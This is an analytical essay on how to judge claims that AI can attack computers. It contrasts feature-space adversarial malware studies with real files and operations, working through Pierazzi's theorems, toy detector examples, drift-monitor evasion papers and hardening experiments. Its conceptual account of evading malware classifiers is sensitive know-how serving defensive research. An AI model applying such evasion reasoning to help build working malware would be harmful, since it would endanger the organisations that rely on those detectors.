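# Feature-Space Demonstrations and Real-World Attacks: Judging Claims about AI Offensive Cyber Capability

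## The difference between a demonstration and a working attack

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to get into computer systems without permission and then steal from them, damage them or take them over. Researchers, AI companies and governments now test whether AI systems have this ability or give it to their users. In some tests, a program edits a list of numbers and nobody makes a file. In others, an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and act on the results) spends hours attacking a practice network. People tend to describe both by saying that AI can attack computers.

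### Malware, detectors and feature vectors

Malware is software written to do harm, for example to steal confidential data or to lock up files and demand a ransom. A detector is a program that labels files as malicious or benign. The oldest kind, the signature-based detector, compares a suspicious file with a database of known malware, so it can recognise only malware that somebody has already collected and confirmed (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*). Machine learning is of interest because a classifier trained on many malicious and benign files may pick up patterns that carry over to malware nobody has catalogued yet.

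Most such classifiers work from numbers that summarise the file. The designers choose properties to measure, called features, and software computes them for each file, producing a list called the feature vector. Suppose a crude detector uses three features: the file's size in kilobytes, the number of sections (the blocks that make up a Windows program), and whether the file contains a web address. A 480-kilobyte program with five sections and a web address becomes (480, 5, 1). The detector receives only these numbers, so if two programs share all three and only one steals passwords, it cannot tell which.

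Real vectors are much longer. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset covering more than 3.2 million files, represents each file with 2,568 numbers, up from 2,381 in the previous version. The numbers record the file's size, statistics about its bytes, entries in its headers, the presence of 76 strings or patterns of text, details of its digital signature, and warnings from software that fails to read the file properly. These are all static features, which can be collected without running the file. Other detectors use dynamic features, which come from running the file in an isolated environment and watching what it does.

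A classifier also needs labels to learn from, and these are less certain than they sound. Joyce and colleagues based theirs on agreement between antivirus products, using verdicts from about 70 of them. They labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. They excluded the files in between.

Limited access to malware files is probably one reason why so much work stays in feature space (the set of all possible vectors) and never reaches problem space (the set of real files), though the difficulty of working with real files is surely a bigger one. Joyce and colleagues published the vectors but could not publish the files, which have to be downloaded from the scanning service with an access key. Ling and colleagues note that security companies mostly treat their malware samples as private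 property. Someone with only the public vectors can change the numbers but has no program to modify. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, put the number of malware papers at roughly 40 out of more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool classifiers, and added that many of the 40 "remain only in the feature space".

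### Vulnerabilities, exploits and practice targets

A vulnerability is a weakness in legitimate software, and an exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". An input that triggers the fault may be useless to an attacker, since often it only crashes the program. An exploit has to turn the fault into a breach of security, such as reading off-limits files or running code with privileges the attacker should not have. It usually also has to get around protections added to operating systems and browsers over decades, largely to stop faults from becoming breaches.

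Much of the testing of AI systems uses capture-the-flag exercises. These are contained hacking tasks, many of them adapted from human competitions, in which the solver has to find a hidden string, the flag, and submit it. They are easy to score because the string is either right or wrong, but it is harder to tell what a correct string proves. Although Wang and colleagues put the flag where only unauthorised code can reach it, they treat capturing it as necessary but not sufficient, because an agent might get there through a different, easier weakness or by copying a published exploit. They have a second AI agent check the record of each attempt for this.

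A cyber range is a larger practice target. *Cyber Ranges*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and applications, connected to a simulated internet, where people can practise safely and legally. A range lets an evaluator test a whole sequence of steps, from finding a way in, to moving between machines, to reaching the data. How closely it resembles a company's network depends on what its builders include. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and that models were not penalised for actions that would have set off security alerts. Such a range can't show whether an intruder who set off the same alerts in a well-run company would quickly lose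 access.

### Six claims inside "AI can attack X"

"AI can attack X" can refer to at least six different claims. They are ordered roughly by how much must be true outside the laboratory for each to hold.

1. *The vector claim.* Researchers changed a feature vector, and the detector's label went from malicious to benign.
2. *The file claim.* Someone built a real file that carries the change.
3. *The function claim.* The file runs, and it behaves as the original did.
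4. *The defence claim.* The working file gets past a defence that people actually use.
5. *The operation claim.* An attack on a defended target reaches its goal.
6. *The uplift claim.* Attackers achieve more with the AI system than they could have without it.

Neighbouring claims on this list can be further apart than they look, as the vector claim and the file claim are. In the toy detector above, changing (480, 5, 1) to (480, 7, 1) means typing a different digit. Producing a program with seven sections, the same size and the same behaviour takes engineering work, and for some vectors no corresponding program exists. Ling and colleagues therefore separate "adversarial features", which fool the classifier as numbers, from "adversarial malware", which is a file.

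Even an actual file may be useless to an attacker. It has to keep to the format the operating system expects, run, and still do its harm. Ling and colleagues treat these as separate requirements, and a file can meet the first two but fail the third, as when a program opens normally but no longer steals anything. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run both through a set of tests and compare the results. A claim that a file "behaves as before" therefore means only that it passed those tests, and a reader should know which tests they were.

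The defence claim is about real security products, while a laboratory study often uses a single classifier, sometimes one the researchers trained themselves. The antivirus products behind the EMBER2024 labels use signatures, hand-written rules of thumb and machine learning, so a file that fools one classifier must still get past the rest. A company may also have people watching its network, and the operation claim begins there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes the stages of a typical attack, from picking a target to breaking in and keeping access long enough to steal or destroy something. According to its chapter on cyberattacks, most evaluations test isolated skills rather than the full sequence.

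The same list applies to work on exploits, except that no feature vector is involved. An input that crashes a program is roughly equivalent to the file claim, because it is a real object that does not yet do an attacker's job. A working exploit supports the function claim, and also part of the defence claim if the researchers left the usual protections switched on. A model that completes every step on an undefended range does not fit the list neatly, because it has carried out the whole operation but not against a defended target.

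Each claim on the list does not necessarily depend on the one before it. A criminal who logs in with a stolen password may never need malware, so an operation can succeed without involving feature vectors. The uplift claim depends least on the others.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with an AI system than with the best tools otherwise available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's wording, which counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If a working exploit for a weakness is already free to download, an AI system that writes another one shows real skill but gives the attacker no uplift.

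A model that fails every exercise when working alone might still help a beginner a good deal by explaining an error message at the right moment. Tests of what a model can do alone therefore do not settle the uplift claim, which requires a comparison between people. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, where half the participants had AI tools and half did not. Uplift also depends on who the attackers are and when it is measured. Once capable AI tools are free to everyone, they become part of what is "otherwise available", and a new model adds uplift only if it is more helpful than they are.

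Estimating risk takes more than solid evidence of uplift. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) borrow the usual scheme from risk analysis, which covers what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how bad it would be. A capability test addresses the first and part of the second. It does not show whether criminals would bother to adopt the method or how much damage they would do with it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda complain that many papers still present a completed task as direct evidence of risk.

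### How a headline moves a result along the list

Suppose a newspaper runs the headline "AI defeats antivirus 95% of the time" about a hypothetical study. In the study, researchers train a classifier on a public set of feature vectors. They take the vectors of 1,000 malicious files, use a program to alter some of the numbers in each, and run the altered vectors through the classifier, which labels 950 of them benign. The 95% figure is sound as a claim about feature vectors.

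Someone with antivirus software on a laptop will read the claim that AI "defeats antivirus" 95% of the time as being at least about products like theirs. Many will think it means that criminals with AI now get in nineteen times out of twenty. These readers misunderstand nearly every word, although nobody has lied. "Antivirus" here means a single classifier that no company sells, "defeats" means that the classifier's label changed, and the 95% is a share of altered vectors rather than of attacks. Suppose the researchers then try to build the files and manage 200, of which 60 still run as before and 3 get past a commercial product. The 95% would still be correct, as it would be if none got past the product.

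A sceptic can make the opposite mistake with the same study, by concluding that antivirus software is safe from this kind of attack because no file ever existed. The researchers in the first version of the story showed that the classifier has blind spots. They never tried to build a file, so they have no failed attempts to report, and whether a working program can sit in one of those blind spots remains an open question.

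### What each mistake costs

When people read too much into a result, they put effort in the wrong place. Lukošiūtė and Swanda offer the history of adversarial examples as a warning. A founding paper from 2013 had more than 18,000 citations by the time they wrote, over 7,700 of them in work on fooling image classifiers. Yet they found a "striking absence" of documented cases in which criminals had used the mathematically optimised version of the technique to do harm. People who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company whose detector fails may never notice, or may notice and not publish. But it does show that a research field can grow very large before anyone knows whether attackers are interested in its techniques.

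Defences can be built on the same error. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), general-purpose methods for hardening classifiers protect only against small changes to the input, which is unrealistic for malware. A doctored photograph still has to look right to a person, so small changes matter there, but a malware author has no particular reason to limit how much the feature values change as long as the program works. A team that guards against small changes in feature space may be spending money to stop something no attacker was going to do, when it could have spent that money on installing security updates.

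Overstated claims also make later warnings less credible. A security manager who hears in spring that AI defeats 95% of antivirus software, and sees nothing unusual by autumn, will discount the next warning, even if it rests on much better evidence.

People who know these limits well can make the opposite mistake and read too little into results. Every laboratory finding differs in some way from a real attack, so a determined sceptic can always wait for proof of the next claim on the list. Tests may also understate what is possible. A benchmark uses only one arrangement of the software that connects a model to its tools, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, and attackers may build a better one. Evaluators also limit the computing used in each attempt, and an attacker with more money could continue past that limit. Because defences take time to improve, an organisation that waits for a proven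 operation against a similar target will start its repairs only after another organisation has been attacked, and perhaps after it has been attacked itself.

How much evidence to demand therefore depends on the decision it will inform. The AI Security Institute's advice to organisations is mostly routine maintenance: regular updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. These measures help against attackers with or without AI, so even weak evidence justifies them. Rebuilding a detector around a threat that exists only as altered feature vectors is expensive and protects against little else, so it makes sense to ask first whether anyone has produced an actual file.

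## Why a changed feature vector may match no program

Pierazzi and colleagues developed a small mathematical theory of the gap between an altered feature vector and a working file. It covers attacks that edit an existing object until a classifier mislabels it. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of evading and hardening malware detectors, takes its criteria for a real attack from this theory.

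### No way back from the numbers

The software that computes the features, written φ (the Greek letter phi), takes an object z, such as a program, and returns a vector x, so φ(z) = x. An attacker who has found a vector that the classifier labels benign would like to run φ backwards to get a program, but for software this is usually impossible.

Because φ discards information, many different programs share a vector such as (480, 5, 1), and the vector does not determine which of them to write (φ is not injective). A worse obstacle is that some vectors match no program at all (φ is not surjective). *Tarallo* (2025) makes this point about detectors that read the sequence of requests a program sends to the operating system. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example from PDF documents.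 Adding an object to a document makes the file bigger, so if nothing else changes, no real file matches a vector in which the object has appeared and the file has shrunk.

The attacker also has no gradient to follow. With an image classifier, the attacker can use calculus to work out how brightening a pixel slightly would change the final score, and can keep adjusting pixels in whatever direction helps. Program features mostly jump from one value to another, and φ, which maps a program to its feature vector, has no derivative. An attacker who wants a working program therefore has to try edits and check which vectors they produce.

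The same problem arises outside malware. *CaFA* (2025) reports that feature-space attacks on classifiers for tabular data are often unrealizable, and that its authors knew of no general technique for attacking real objects that works across fields.

### The search in feature space

A feature-space attack changes the feature vector x directly, without editing the program. It adds δ (delta), a list of changes with one entry for each feature, to produce the altered vector x + δ. The changes must obey a set of rules, Ω (omega). For an image, Ω might keep every pixel between 0 and 255. For software, it often allows the attacker to add features but not remove them, because removing something from a program may break it. The attacker looks for the permitted δ that minimises f(x + δ), where f is the classifier's score for "malicious" minus its score for "benign". If f(x + δ) is below zero, the label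 changes to "benign" and the attack succeeds.

Here is a detector small enough to check by hand. It has four yes-or-no features, and it flags any file that scores above 0:

score = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ + 0.8x₄ − 1.5

A malicious sample has the vector (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 1.5. Suppose Ω lets the attacker switch features on but not off. That leaves four possible vectors, including the original.

| Vector | Score | Label |
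|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | malicious |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | −0.5 | benign |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 2.3 | malicious |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.3 | malicious |

The search returns δ = (0, 0, 1, 0), which means switching on x₃ and leaving the other features unchanged. A study that works only with vectors stops here and counts this result as a success.

### Four demands on a real edit

In problem space, the attacker applies a transformation T, or a sequence of them, instead of adding δ. This turns the object z into a new object T(z). Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that T(z) must meet.

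*Available transformations* are the edits that this attacker can make. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* points out that some changes, such as removing an imported function, require the program's source code. Someone who rents malware from its author may not have that code.

*Preserved semantics* means that the edited object still does what the attacker needs it to do.

*Plausibility* means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it. This is hard to test automatically, so researchers usually have to ask people. How much plausibility matters depends on who inspects the object. A victim never examines the bytes of a program, but an analyst at a security company may.

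*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the edit survives any clean-up the defender does before the file reaches the classifier. A defender might remove code that can never run, which would undo an attack that depends on such code. Formally, if A is the clean-up step and T(z) is the edited program, then A(T(z)) = T(z).

Pierazzi and colleagues call the four constraints together Γ (gamma). Γ determines Ω, because the constraints on real objects limit which changes to the vector are possible. But Ω captures only part of Γ. For example, if size is not among the features, Ω cannot include a requirement that the edited program be about as large as ordinary software. They then built an attack on Android apps that was meant to satisfy all four constraints. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) later re-examined it in *DroidBreaker* and rated as low the share of its apps that kept their intended behaviour.

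### "Still works" means "passed these tests"

Of the four, readers are most likely to take preserved semantics for granted, but no general procedure can tell whether two programs always behave the same.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. For any program P, let program A print "done", and let program B run P, discard its output, and then print "done". B behaves identically to A if P finishes, but never prints anything if P runs forever. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore let us decide whether any program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in a 1951 doctoral dissertation to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and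 others lack.

In some cases, there is still a good argument that an edit leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, such as when it adds a block of data that the program never reads. Pierazzi and colleagues allow for semantics preserved "by construction" in this way. But the argument applies only to the edit as designed. The tool that makes the edit may have bugs, and a program that checks its own file for tampering will detect the extra data.

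Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define equivalence relative to a set of tests, so two studies can both report that 90% of their altered files still work when one checked that the files open and the other compared what they did over several minutes. Tests can also pass a broken copy, because some malware stays quiet when it detects that it is running in an analyst's test environment. If neither the original nor the edited copy does anything there, the two match whether or not the copy can still do harm.

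### Side effects

Real edits seldom change one feature at a time. Pierazzi and colleagues give the example of adding a call to an operating-system function. The call needs valid parameters, and it may need supporting code before it can run, and each addition can switch on features that the attacker never wanted to touch. They call these side-effect features and collect them in a vector η (eta). The real object therefore lands at

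φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

and not at x + δ.

In the four-feature detector example, the attacker wants δ = (0, 0, 1, 0). If the real edit that switches on x₃ also switches on x₄, then η = (0, 0, 0, 1), the file's vector is (1, 1, 1, 1), the score is 0.3, and the detector flags the file again. The feature-space calculation gave the correct score for (1, 1, 1, 0), but this edit does not produce that vector.

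Side effects can also help the attacker. If x₄ had a weight of −0.8, the same side effect would lower the score from −0.5 to −1.3. But if the attacker has already found the lowest score that Ω permits, a real file can at best match it.

Some side effects follow from arithmetic. Many detectors use histograms, which record what share of a file's bytes take each possible value. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* observes that an attacker can lower such a share without removing anything. If 30 bytes out of 100 have a certain value, adding 50 bytes with other values lowers their share from 30% to 20%. Because the shares always sum to 100%, nobody can change just one of them. A feature-space search that alters a single entry in a histogram therefore produces a vector that no file could have.

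Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can predict η. Pierazzi and colleagues considered it generally infeasible where φ has neither an inverse nor a derivative, since nobody can write Γ down as a formula and the same code may cause different side effects in different programs. Scano and colleagues disagree about one much-studied detector, Drebin, whose features record whether an Android app contains particular components. For their own small edits, they could tabulate in advance which features each one would change. But they accept that larger edits, like those in the earlier Android attack, bring in supporting code whose effects cannot feasibly be estimated beforehand, which narrows the disagreement. Presence-or-absence features must also be about the easiest case to predict, and I would not expect the tabulation to carry over to histograms.

 

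An attack can still succeed when the file misses the intended vector. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that use an approximate inverse of φ. The attacker builds a file that should have the vector x′, but its computed features differ from x′. Such files have still evaded antivirus scanners in experiments. The attacker needs a file whose vector is on the benign side of the boundary, and many vectors besides x′ may lie there.

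### What the two theorems prove

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about how the two kinds of attack are related.

By Theorem 1, a valid edit can make the classifier mislabel z only if some δ permitted by Ω makes it mislabel x + δ. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a valid edit works but no permitted δ does. Because Γ determines Ω, any change that a valid edit produces in the feature vector, side effects included, must obey Ω. The difference between the edited file's vector and x is therefore a permitted δ that works, which contradicts the assumption.

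Theorem 2 gives a strict sufficient condition. A feature-space solution must exist, and for *every* δ that Ω permits, there must be a valid edit that produces exactly x + δ, with no side effects. The attacker can then build whatever solution the search returns, one feature at a time.

Theorem 2 requires every permitted feature change to be achievable by a valid edit, even though one such edit is enough for an attack to exist. In the four-feature example, an edit that reaches (1, 1, 1, 0) is enough, whether or not anyone can reach (1, 1, 0, 1). Pierazzi and colleagues explain in their proof that the attacker may never find that edit, so the theorem describes an attacker who is sure to succeed. Most software does not meet the theorem's condition. This does not show that attacks on software are impossible, only that the attacker must search for a working edit and may not find one.

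Digital images come close to meeting this condition. An attacker can set almost any pixel to any whole number from 0 to 255 without changing its neighbours, and the result is still a valid picture. The main remaining requirement is that people still see the same thing in it. Researchers usually handle this by capping the size of the change, and the cap is easy to include in Ω. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore list the side effects of image attacks as zero, and Ling and colleagues note that the usual feature-space methods can generate adversarial images directly. Many of the problems with malware studies come from applying those methods to programs, which lack the property of images that made them work. Even with images, attackers have less freedom when they must produce a physical object. Researchers who printed eyeglass frames to fool a face-recognition system could use only colours that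 a printer could reproduce, and the attack did not work under every kind of lighting or at every distance from the camera.

Corollary 2.1 covers the case between these extremes, where the attacker can freely control some of the features but not others. The attacker can then search among the free features alone, and any solution found there corresponds to a real object. Pierazzi and colleagues list one attack on Windows programs as having zero side effects, because it only adds redundant bytes and targets a detector that reads raw bytes. For a study that never builds a file, the best available defence is to argue from the corollary that it changed only features of this kind. The argument has to cover all of Γ, so it fails if the changes would break the program or be removed by preprocessing, even if the features can be changed independently.

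### When a failed search rules an attack out

The theorems imply that a failed feature-space search can rule out a working file that evades the detector without anyone building one, but a successful search does not prove that such a file exists. For example, if the weight of x₃ in the example were −1 instead of −2, the four permitted vectors would score 1.5, 0.5, 2.3 and 1.3. All are above 0, so no edit that obeys Ω could get this sample past the detector.

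That conclusion needs a complete search. Four vectors are easy to check, but 2,568 features, the number in EMBER2024, would allow 2²⁵⁶⁸ vectors, a 774-digit number, even if each feature were only a yes or no. Researchers therefore mostly use partial searches. Tong and colleagues, for example, changed one randomly chosen feature at a time until no single change helped, and repeated this from several starting points. If a partial search finds nothing, a solution may still exist among the unchecked vectors.

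The conclusion also depends on having the right Ω. If the attacker can in fact switch x₂ off, then (1, 0, 1, 0) is possible and scores −0.5 under the new weights, so the proof of safety fails. An Ω that is too tight gives false reassurance in this way, and one that is too loose produces false alarms.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* describes a case where a proof does rule out attacks. Its detectors are monotonic, meaning the malicious score never falls when a feature rises. If the attacker's edits can only raise features or leave them unchanged, a flagged file stays flagged no matter how many edits the attacker makes. In the experiments, eight attacks on 200 malicious files failed every time against a monotonic neural network that used 40 hand-picked features. But this network was much worse at separating malware from ordinary software. On a scale where 50% is guessing and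 100% is perfect separation, it scored 69.0%, while an ordinary network with the same features scored 89.9%. The ordinary network also resisted all the attacks, but without a proof that it would resist others.

With the much larger EMBER feature set, the monotonic network resisted attacks only 71.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the ordinary network. The mathematics was still correct, but the assumption that an attacker can't lower feature values was false, because EMBER includes histograms whose entries an attacker can lower.

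Tong and colleagues measured how much a better Ω improves a detector's robustness. They took a detector of malicious PDFs with 6,087 yes-or-no features and attacked it with software that edits real documents and checks that they still misbehave. The detector withstood the attack on 16% of 100 test files. Retraining it on feature-space attacks, with an Ω that included no knowledge of PDFs, raised this to 62%, while retraining on the real attack raised it to 96%. They then identified eight "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious function. Retraining on feature-space attacks that left these features unchanged gave 87%. On another PDF detector, which looks at content rather than structure, retraining with the cruder Ω was enough to reach 100%.

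Even the conserved features were less fixed than they seemed. Tong and colleagues wrote another attack that exploited a bug in the software that computes a PDF detector's features, and it always defeated a classifier built only on conserved features. A correct Ω therefore has to account for mistakes in φ as well as how malware works.

Defenders can protect themselves by deliberately making Ω too loose. Li and colleagues relaxed the side-effect constraint when they trained their detector, so it learned to resist changes that real files might never show, and it held up against many practical attacks. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, trains detectors on vectors that correspond to no program at all. The method shifts the vectors of harmless programs towards a malware family that has only a few samples. Rullo reports that this improves the detection of new variants. So a vector that is useless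 to an attacker may still be useful in training, though Tong and colleagues found that giving the imaginary attacker more freedom can reduce accuracy on ordinary files.

A failed search means much less when it is over real files. Rullo considers the set of all working variants of a malicious program that a given detector would label benign. That set may be empty, and then no attack of this kind can succeed. But even if it is not empty, no fixed number of attempts guarantees finding a member. A team that builds 10,000 variants and gets none past the detector has learned something about its own method, but it cannot tell from the failures alone whether a working variant that evades the detector exists.

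## Experiments that change feature vectors only

A feature-only study usually has the same design as the imagined study behind the 95% headline. Researchers train a classifier on public feature vectors, alter malicious vectors held out from training, and report the evasion rate, which is the share of altered vectors that the classifier labels benign. They don't need a malware sample or an isolated machine to run one on.

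Researchers first crafted such attacks against image recognition systems, as Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam recount in *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021). In 2017 Kathrin Grosse and colleagues applied the method to neural networks that classify Android apps, allowing only additions to an app's features.

Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan published MalGAN in the same year. It trains one neural network to alter malware vectors and a second to imitate the detector, because the attacker sees only the detector's decisions. According to Tong and colleagues, MalGAN cut the share of malicious samples caught from over 90% to 0%. Because it only adds features, they counted it among realizable attacks in their PDF experiments, though they conceded that its variants are "not implemented as actual PDF files". Even with 0% of the altered vectors caught, the claim that MalGAN works on real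 files still rests on an argument that somebody could make the same additions to a file.

### Two studies from 2026

The design is still in use nine years later, and two recent papers apply it to drift monitors. Malware changes over time, so a company may run a monitor alongside its classifier to raise an alarm when new files stop resembling the old ones. Both papers try to get malicious vectors past the classifier and the monitor at the same time.

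*Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) used BODMAS, a public dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows programs with 2,381 features each. The attacker had full access to a neural network that was over 95% accurate, and could change every feature by up to a fixed fraction of its standard deviation. The evasion rate was 3.10% with a limit of 0.005 standard deviations and 72.04% with a limit of 0.1.

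Even the 3.10% probably contains little evasion. Acharya and Zhang counted every malicious vector that ended up labelled benign, which would include any that the classifier had missed before the attack. The rate was also 3.10% with a budget ten times smaller, which suggests that the attack had little effect.

The higher figure has a different problem. Suppose the number of sections in a program has a standard deviation of 3. A budget of 0.1 then lets the attacker change five sections to 5.3. No program has 5.3 sections, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives five again. Other features can take fractional values, but many of them vary together in real files, and the search ignores this. Acharya and Zhang explain in their methods section that they are measuring how sensitive the classifier and the monitor are. But in the abstract they ask whether an attacker can "generate adversarial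 malware samples", so someone who reads only the abstract could easily mistake the result for a claim about files.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, took more care over what an attacker can change. On the BODMAS dataset, they let the attacker increase the values of only 17 of the 2,381 features, which earlier work had identified as safe to modify. The attacker could not see inside the victim's classifier, but used a tenth of the training data to build a substitute and look for one change that worked on all malware. The evasion rate was still about 78% under the tightest limit on the size of the change, and between 96% and 100% under the loosest, depending on the substitute.

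The restriction rules out impossible moves, such as deleting an imported function, and the evasion rate stayed high without them. So the classifier's weakness can't be due only to the attacker having too much freedom. If the attacker could also raise each of the 17 features without changing the other 2,364, every altered vector would correspond to a real file.

Yang and colleagues held the other 2,364 features fixed and did not report rebuilding any programs to see whether those features stay fixed. Their example of a harmless edit, adding unused space to the end of a program, also changes the byte histogram, which is among the features. The tightest limit lets the attacker add a quarter of a feature's range in the training data, so a feature that ran from 0 to 400 could rise by 100. Yang and colleagues assume that a program would still work after a change that large.

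The Android half of the same paper has no comparable restriction. The attacker may switch on any of 16,978 yes-or-no features, up to a cap, and evasion rates ranged from 71% to 99%. The same table lists results for the tightly restricted Windows attacker and the much freer Android attacker under one heading, "attack success rate".

### How much of the literature never builds a file

Pierazzi and colleagues found in an early count that many of about 40 malware papers stayed in feature space. There appears to be no similar later count, and later authors mostly describe the balance in words. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) wrote that researchers had explored adversarial malware "predominantly" in feature space, although they also cite a growing body of work on actual programs.

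*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) lists ten feature-space attacks from 2018 to 2021 that respect at least some constraints of their field. None of the ten targets malware files, and five deal with network intrusion or botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Four treat each feature in isolation, which can produce records whose total bytes no longer equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that careful feature-space work was rare outside a few fields.

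A different kind of survey examines what attackers do. The best-known one, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, states its conclusion in its title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's team worked with industry and could not identify a real attacker who had used gradients to craft an attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) gives some reasons why this would be so for network intrusion. Outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients, and its owners do not set it up for outsiders to query, but attackers can make simple changes blindly, without gradients or queries.

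This is evidence that real criminals don't resemble Acharya and Zhang's attacker, who has full access to the target model. Yang and colleagues avoid the need for that access by computing gradients on a substitute model, but the survey gives no reason to think that criminals do that either. However, the survey can't show that nobody has tried.

### The case for working with vectors

The main argument for feature-only experiments is speed. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed several attacks on a Windows malware detector. A standard gradient method altered one vector in 0.002 seconds, while a method that edits real programs and checks that they still run took 45.3 seconds, or 22,650 times as long. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues worked with a detector that reads reports of what a program does when it runs. They estimated that running every altered program to produce these reports would take about seven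 years on their equipment, whereas editing the reports directly took 45 hours.

Researchers can also defend the design as a worst-case test, because if a complete search finds no vector that evades the detector, no working file can evade it either. But feature-only studies usually permit only small changes, and edits to real programs can be large. For each altered sample, Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the distance it had moved by the distance from the original to the nearest benign sample that the classifier recognised as benign. The ratio averaged 42 for the real programs and at most 0.02 for the vectors. A few extreme files may have inflated the average of 42. Even so, many of the real programs probably lay well outside the region that the vector attacks had searched, so a detector that is safe inside that region could still fail against them.

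I find the third argument, that vectors help to compare detectors, more convincing, provided the comparison stays within one study. The budgets in the two 2026 papers use different units, so their evasion rates cannot be compared. Within their own experiment, Yang and colleagues found that larger changes fooled the classifier more often but could make the whole attack less successful against one type of drift monitor, because the altered vectors no longer resembled anything in the training data. A single evasion rate would not show this effect. A designer of drift monitors can use the result before anyone builds a file.

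### Does training on impossible vectors stop real attacks?

Hardening experiments test more directly whether altered feature vectors can stand in for real attacks. To harden a detector, researchers add altered samples, correctly labeled "malicious", to its training data and retrain it. If unrealistic samples, which are easy to produce, are a good substitute for real attacks, a detector hardened on them should also withstand realistic ones. The table shows the share of realistic attacks that each detector withstood.

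| Detector | Before hardening | Hardened on unrealistic changes | Hardened on realistic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF structure (Tong and colleagues) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDF content (Tong and colleagues) | 2% | 100% | 96% |
| Windows programs (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |
| Botnet traffic (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
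| Part of a commercial antivirus (Tsingenopoulos and colleagues) | 26.2% | 27.8% | 100% |

The Windows row weakens the case for vectors most. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained a detector on part of a collection of 17,584 programs, half of them malicious, with 24,222 features each. They then hardened copies of it on altered versions of 1,500 malicious samples, using a different method for each copy. They attacked every copy with real programs that they had checked still worked. Hardening with the gradient method added about half a percentage point. Using 6,000 samples instead of 1,500 did not help.

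A second vector method obeyed every constraint the team wrote down for Windows files, such as that the number of listed imports cannot exceed the total. It did no better, and the detector withstood slightly fewer attacks than before (75.8%). This should worry anyone who relies on a restricted list of features, because a vector can pass every check the designers thought of and still look nothing like the result of a real edit.

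In the botnet test, even the "realistic" attack changed only feature vectors. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet detectors that altered real traffic, so they used one designed to stay within the limits of what traffic can look like. Training on vectors from the gradient method gave complete protection against this attack, although none of those vectors obeyed the constraints on network traffic. The test therefore shows only that training on one vector attack can protect a detector against another, more realistic one.

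Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied a model from a widely used antivirus product, using reports from 26,200 programs. Gradient-based training barely helped. Training on changes that a real program could cause in its report cut the attack's success rate from 73.8% to zero when the attacker could make up to 1,000 changes, and to 1.6% with up to 2,000. This experiment also took place mostly in feature space, because the researchers edited the reports and confirmed on only a handful of programs that the changes worked in practice. They argue that defenders can justifiably take this shortcut, since an attacker has to produce a working program and a defender only needs to know what its report would look like. That seems right to me, as long as the list of possible changes is correct. The 0% also depends on that list, because the final attack used the same kinds of change as the training.

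The same caution applies to much of the table's last column, because a detector has an advantage when it is tested on the attack it was trained on. When Tong and colleagues tried several other attacks, the detectors they had hardened with real PDF files were quite fragile. Those hardened in feature space, with the features that malware needs held fixed, stayed robust against all of these attacks. This is the best experimental evidence for feature-space training, but the result depends on someone first working out which features to hold fixed.

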